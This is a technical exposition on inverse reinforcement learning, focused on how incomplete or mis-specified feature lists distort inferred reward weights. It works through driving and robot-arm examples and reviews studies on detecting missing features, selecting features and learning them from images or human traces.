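The learner estimates the reward weights and the parameters of prospect theory together. The parameter γ controls how the expert distorts probabilities. At γ = 1 a probability p counts as p, but at γ = 0.5 a 1% chance of the worst outcome counts as about 12%. The expert also judges outcomes relative to a reference point, so adding a constant to every outcome can change the choice unless the reference point moves by the same amount.

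The experiments used simulated users, five features and seven possible actions, with 50 simulated outcomes for each action in each scene. When the users followed prospect theory, the joint learner chose better actions in new scenes than a learner that assumed expected utility. When the users maximised expected utility, the simpler learner did better because the extra parameters made learning less efficient. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary and have not yet tested the method on people. They also score each learner by the value of the actions it selects, not by how close its weights are to the true ones, so a learner that partly confused caution with preference could still score well.

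## What if the features themselves are incomplete or unknown?

Singh and colleagues used the same six features for every driver in their study, and that list may have left out something participant 5 cared about. Most methods share this weakness because they take the list of features as known. Junca and Leiva (2025) note in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* that finding such a list is generally nontrivial in practice.

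An engineer may have too many candidate features, may have left out one that matters, or may have only raw data such as camera images. A missing feature is probably the most dangerous of these problems, because the remaining weights can still look well identified.

### A weight depends on the rest of the list

The driver in the running example has weights of 0.75 on closeness and 0.25 on slowness. Suppose another engineer records slowness too, but replaces closeness with "strain", defined as closeness plus slowness. The same cost is now

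0.75 × closeness + 0.25 × slowness = 0.75 × strain − 0.5 × slowness.

Options A, B and C still cost 0.625, 0.4 and 0.275, so the driver behaves identically in every situation. But the weight on slowness changes from 0.25 to −0.5, although both engineers measure slowness the same way. A weight gives the effect on cost of raising one feature while holding the others on the list fixed. With strain fixed, a driver can become slower only by also leaving a wider gap, which this driver likes.

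The same can happen with any list. Let A be an invertible matrix, meaning a recombination of the features that one can undo. If Aφ replaces the features φ, and (A⁻¹)ᵀc replaces the weights c, then

(A⁻¹)ᵀc · Aφ = c·φ.

No behaviour can distinguish the two descriptions, whatever the observer assumes about how the expert chooses. The simplex constraint can't show which is right either, since it excludes the weights (0.75, −0.5) only because the second engineer chose an awkward list of features. Even the number of relevant features depends on the list. An engineer who used 0.75 × closeness + 0.25 × slowness as a single feature would report that the driver cares about only one thing.

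### An omitted feature can hide behind a recorded one

Consider a different driver, who has weights of 0.5 on closeness to the car ahead, 0.25 on slowness and 0.25 on closeness to the car behind. The engineer doesn't record the car behind. On a busy road, the slower this driver goes, the closer the next car comes, and the two features always have the same value. The true cost there is

0.5 × closeness ahead + 0.25 × slowness + 0.25 × slowness,

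so a learner with enough data infers weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

| Road | Option | Closeness ahead | Slowness | Closeness behind | True cost | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Busy | B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Busy | C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Quiet | Slow lane | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Quiet | Fast lane | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

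On the busy road, the learner's predictions are perfect, and more data from that road would only make it more confident. On the quiet road, the slow lane is empty, and an impatient motorist in the fast lane follows closely. Closeness behind now falls as slowness rises, so the learner ranks the lanes in the wrong order. At β = 10, the driver takes the slow lane 73% of the time, while the learner predicts 12%.

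Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. If the omitted feature equals *a* times the recorded one plus a constant, the learner adds *a* times the omitted feature's weight to the recorded feature's weight. Here *a* is 1, so slowness gets a weight of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the engineer had collected all the data on roads where closeness behind was 1 − slowness, *a* would be −1. The two weights would cancel, and the learner would conclude that the driver doesn't mind going slowly.

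Recording the third feature on the busy road would not determine its weight, because any split of the 0.5 between slowness and closeness behind would fit the data. But it would let the observer see the problem, since two identical columns fail the rank tests described earlier. If the third feature's column is missing, the data pass those tests and the problem goes undetected.

### Erratic choices as a warning

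An omitted feature is easier to notice if it varies independently of the recorded ones. Suppose the impatient driver is sometimes in the slow lane. Closeness behind is then 0.8 in the slow lane and 0.2 in the fast lane, so the true costs become 0.5 and 0.3, and an exact minimiser takes the fast lane. If both situations are equally common, the observer sees the same recorded feature values for the two lanes every time but sees each lane chosen half the time, so a consistent driver's choices look random.

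Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this symptom as a warning in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. After each demonstration, their robot updates a joint probability distribution over the feature weights and the inverse temperature β. If some weights explain a demonstration well, the distribution concentrates on those weights and a high β. If none do, the distribution stays spread over all the weights and settles on the lowest values of β. Bobu and colleagues first fix the length of the weight vector at 1, because a low β could otherwise just mean that the weights were large.

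In tests, 12 people guided a robot arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list contained three features: movement speed, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop.

| Instruction | Feature on the list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Correct weights and high β for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No clear weights, and low β |
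| The same, from another starting position | No | Avoidance of the laptop, with high β, for some demonstrations; low β for others |
| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, correct weights from all 12 |

The third row shows the same problem as the busy road example. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently learned the wrong preference. In the fourth row, the right feature was on the list, but people lowered the cup gradually, whereas the optimal path under the robot's cost went straight down to the table and stayed there. A low β can therefore mean a missing feature, a clumsy demonstrator or a badly defined feature. Bobu and colleagues also expect missed alarms to become more common as the feature list grows, because a richer set of costs can explain almost any single demonstration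 as slightly noisy.

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The robot then compares the actual push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)],

where k is the number of joints and λ is the weight on the person's effort. With seven joints and λ = 1, a push of size 3.1 where 3 would have been enough gives an estimate of about 5.7. A push of size 5 gives 0.22, and the person was probably trying to change something that isn't on the list. The lower the estimate, the less the robot changes its weights.

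Another 12 people tried both this method and a version that learned in full from every push. When they corrected something outside the robot's list, such as the angle of the cup, the cautious version's movements were significantly closer to the desired ones. When the feature was on the list, there was no significant difference. The researchers chose the desired movement themselves, so they could compare the results with a known answer, but they scored the features of the resulting movement, not the learned weights. The method also can't learn what the person wanted from a correction outside the list; it only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing.

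### How much would have to be missing?

Low consistency can also arise because the dataset omits information the experts used, a possibility examined in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026). Suppose doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, a standard method concludes that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. The data are equally consistent with the doctors always being right and the dataset being incomplete. Benac and colleagues therefore assume that the experts are near-optimal and ask how much unrecorded information that assumption requires.

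The method first learns one reward for all trajectories from the recorded variables. It then freezes that reward and gives each trajectory its own adjustment, which can raise or lower the reward of each action in certain regions of the state space. A penalty keeps the adjustments as small as possible while they bring the expert's actions closer to optimal. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information is missing.

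Like feature weights, this measure needs a fixed scale. If a learned coefficient multiplied the adjustment, the method could make the adjustment arbitrarily small by increasing the coefficient. Benac and colleagues therefore add the adjustments directly to the reward, through bumps of fixed height. They also hold the temperature of the softmin policy constant, because changing it would change the size of the adjustment needed to explain the same actions.

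They tested the method with 500 simulated expert trajectories in each of three navigation tasks and a cancer simulator, and on real records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure. For the cancer simulator and the patient records, they hid different sets of variables from the learner. The accuracy in the table is the share of expert actions that the model matches. For navigation, it covers only the regions where the hidden variable affects the choice.

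| Setting | Learner observes | Accuracy without adjustments | Accuracy with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden variable behind two choices | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden variables | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All variables but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
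| Cancer simulator | Two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Within each setting, the adjustment is larger when the learner lacks more relevant information. It hardly changes, as it should, when the learner gains variables that carry little information about the treatment. The method fits each adjustment to the same trajectory whose actions it then matches, so its higher accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The experiments test how well the actions match and how large the adjustments are, but not whether the learned reward is the true one.

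The figure of 5.63 for intensive care is hard to interpret because the method counts clinicians' disagreements and mistakes as missing information, along with what they know that isn't in the records. The method can also fail to detect information that is missing. On the busy road, the recorded features predict the driver's choices so well that the method would need no adjustment, and its result would indicate that nothing was missing.

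### Choosing among lists of features

Including every conceivable feature guards against omissions, but with limited data it also gives the learner more ways to fit chance patterns in the demonstrations. An L1 penalty can't remove features when the weights are constrained to the simplex, and the recovery-matrix method discards unnecessary features only if its rank condition holds.

Qu and colleagues choose between whole lists of features by structural risk minimisation, a method from statistical learning theory that adds a penalty for complexity to the error of fit. They measure the error by the gradient of the expected total reward with respect to the parameters of the expert's policy. If the policy is optimal, this gradient is zero, because a slight change in the parameters makes no difference to the total, to a first approximation. For each list, they look for the weights on the simplex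 that bring the estimated gradient closest to zero.

The penalty comes from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Give each of M data points a random label of +1 or −1, find the reward function in the set that agrees best with the labels, and average the agreement over many random labellings. A set that can follow random labels can also follow the noise in real demonstrations. For weighted sums on the simplex, Qu and colleagues bound this complexity at each time step by

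(Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_q) / √M,

where M is the number of trajectories, q is the number of features and Φₚ is the largest size of feature p in the data. They then add up the bounds over the time steps, with weights that depend on the discount factor and the policy. Each extra feature raises the penalty, and four times as many trajectories halve it. The method therefore prefers short lists when data are scarce and accepts longer ones as data accumulate.

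This bound seems stricter than necessary. It allows every weight to reach 1 at the same time, but weights on the simplex must sum to 1. If no feature exceeds Φ, a standard bound for the simplex is Φ√(2 ln q)/√M. For 100 features that is about 3Φ/√M, compared with up to 100Φ/√M from the sum. An overly strict penalty may discard a relevant feature, and the learner would then take the busy road again.

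Qu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated linear system with a quadratic cost. They compared five nested lists of features. The shortest contained only the state and action variables. The next four added, in turn, squares and products of the states, squares and products of the actions, cubic terms in the states, and cubic terms in the actions. The true cost uses quadratic terms in both states and actions, so the third list is the shortest that contains all of its terms. With 1,000 trajectories, the average fit over 50 trials improved up to the third list and then barely changed, while the penalty kept rising. The third list had the lowest average total, though in a few trials a shorter list scored lowest.

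This experiment tests whether the method recovers the true features, which few studies attempt. In a separate experiment that supplied the right features, the error in the weights also fell as the number of trajectories grew. However, the recovery test included the correct list among its five candidates. The procedure always returns the best candidate, even when all of them lack the same feature. This limitation applies whether an engineer or a language model proposes the candidates, since either can miss a feature.

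### Building features from simpler ones

Sometimes the engineer has the right component features but hasn't combined them in the right way. A driver may dislike the right lane only when a lorry is in it, and no weighted sum of "right lane" and "lorry nearby" can express that. In 2010 Levine, Popović and Koltun proposed an algorithm that constructs logical conjunctions, such as "right lane and lorry nearby", from simple component features. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) write in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that it has given good results with discrete states, but that it is unsuitable for continuous states, still needs somebody to design the components, and requires a reward that can be expressed as conjunctions.

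In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues trained regression trees to distinguish the expert's trajectories from others. A regression tree applies a series of tests to the base features, such as whether the gap is below two car lengths, and assigns a number to each final branch. This method allows larger state spaces and continuous rewards, but according to Bobu and colleagues it does much worse than later methods when the demonstrators are not experts.

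A tree's output is also a weighted sum of features, one for each final branch. Each feature is the conjunction of the answers that lead to its branch. Every situation ends in exactly one final branch, so these features are redundant in the same way as the lane indicators.

In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun modelled the cost with a Gaussian process, which treats it as an unknown smooth function and assumes that situations with similar features have similar costs. This model can represent a driver who barely minds a car 20 metres ahead but strongly dislikes one five metres ahead. However, closeness no longer has a single weight. If the cost rises with the square of closeness, a small increase in closeness adds four times as much cost at 0.8 as at 0.2, so the rate at which the driver trades closeness for speed changes with the situation. Where there are no demonstrations, the estimate depends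 mostly on the smoothness assumption.

Neural networks go further and take the raw state as input, for example the positions of all the robot's joints and of the objects around it. Training can still follow the maximum-entropy method. If ω stands for the network's parameters, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

average of ∂C/∂ω under the model − average of ∂C/∂ω in the demonstrations.

For a weighted sum, ∂C/∂c is just the vector of features, and this becomes the earlier comparison of feature averages.

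A neural network can represent costs that nobody would have thought to write down, but it can also represent many that fit the demonstrations without matching what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues imagine a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot can't tell whether the person wants to protect the laptop, keep the cup upright or move in curves. A network leaves vastly more such explanations possible than a list of three features would. A network that takes both states and actions as input can usually also approximate the shaping terms that data from one environment can't rule out.

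The network's internal weights don't help to interpret the learned cost. In a common design, the last layer computes a weighted sum of hidden units, each of which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights and bias that produce a unit's input, and halving its final weight, leaves the cost unchanged. The same cost function can therefore have almost any ratio between its final weights, so an engineer can't read those ratios as preferences.

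### Features from camera images

In *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020) learn a simple cost function from images. They train a network to reconstruct images from a few points, so it learns to place the points on the parts of the scene that vary most. The features are the squared horizontal and vertical distances between each point and its position in an image of the goal. The weights set how much each distance adds to the cost.

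They compare three forms of this cost. With four points, constant weights need eight parameters, while separate weights for each of 25 time steps need 200. An intermediate version lets the weights vary smoothly over time and needs eight parameters for each of a chosen number of time curves. Weights that depend on time can reproduce a movement more closely, but they tie the preference to specific times, and a weight that applies only at step 12 has no obvious meaning for a slower robot or a longer table.

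Das and colleagues calculate how changing each weight would alter the planned movement, then adjust the weights to reduce the squared distance between the planned and demonstrated points. In a simulation with one training demonstration and five test tasks, their method settled on a good solution, while an adaptation of Abbeel and Ng's method kept switching between good and bad ones. For the real arm, they recorded 15 demonstrations in which an object moved only sideways, and trained the costs on either one or ten of them.

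These results measure how well the method imitates the demonstrations. Nobody knows the true cost of the demonstrated movements as a function of these points, and the data can't determine every weight. One of the four points stayed on the background, so its distance from the goal hardly changed, and almost any weight on it would have fit the demonstrations.

### Features taught by people

A demonstration has to convey both what matters and how much it matters. Bobu and colleagues separate the two by letting people teach one feature at a time. To teach closeness to a laptop, a person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They call this movement a feature trace. The person only has to keep the feature from increasing along the way, without assigning it numerical values.

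A network φ then learns the feature from pairs of states. For an earlier state s and a later state s′ on the same trace, training makes

exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

as large as possible, so that earlier states get higher values. A trace with 31 states, the average in the experiments, provides 465 such pairs. A second term in the loss pushes all the starting points towards one value and all the end points towards another. Once the robot has learned all the features, it infers their weights from a few demonstrations by the maximum-entropy method.

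The order of the states doesn't fully determine the feature. If closeness falls along a trace, so does its square, but the two would lead to different trade-offs in the cost. Bobu and colleagues therefore compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 random positions of a real seven-joint arm. When an expert taught them, the networks learned simple features, such as height above the table, well from only four traces. A more complicated feature, which penalised passing between two objects, needed more traces and remained less accurate. The researchers also had to train each network on positions alone or orientations alone, because accidental correlations between the two distorted what it learned. Omitted features cause trouble for the same reason, although here the problem was that the data included too much information.

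The main experiment compared this approach with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. The true reward depended on one, two or three features. The feature-based learner received up to 10 traces for each feature, plus one, two or three demonstrations in total. The neural network received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, which contained more data points. The researchers scaled each learned reward to run from 0 to 1 before measuring its squared error, much as in Amin and Singh's canonical form. The study therefore tests how well each method recovers the true reward, up to a shift and a positive scale factor, as well as how good the resulting movements are.

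When an expert taught the features, the feature-based rewards were significantly closer overall to the true reward than the neural network's. They also produced better movements when the true reward had two or three features, but the neural network did just as well when it had only one.

The results were weaker when 12 newcomers taught the features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the true ones than to random functions, but when the learner built the whole reward from these features, it had no reliable advantage over the neural network. The network had the benefit of learning from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, but a reward built from three taught features also contains the errors in all three.

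Newcomers' features were more useful when the robot lacked only one feature. The learned reward was then significantly more accurate than the neural network's, even though the network also had the known features. The robot can use the estimate of β from the earlier work on pushes to tell when it needs a new feature. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks for traces, adds the new feature with a weight of zero, and then uses the original push to update that weight. This test can fail to detect a missing feature when a known feature happens to explain the push.

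The newcomers all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. A person at home would first have to work out what was bothering them about the robot's behaviour. Bobu and colleagues doubt that people could give useful traces for something as abstract as comfort, yet a passenger's comfort may well be the feature an engineer most wants to add.
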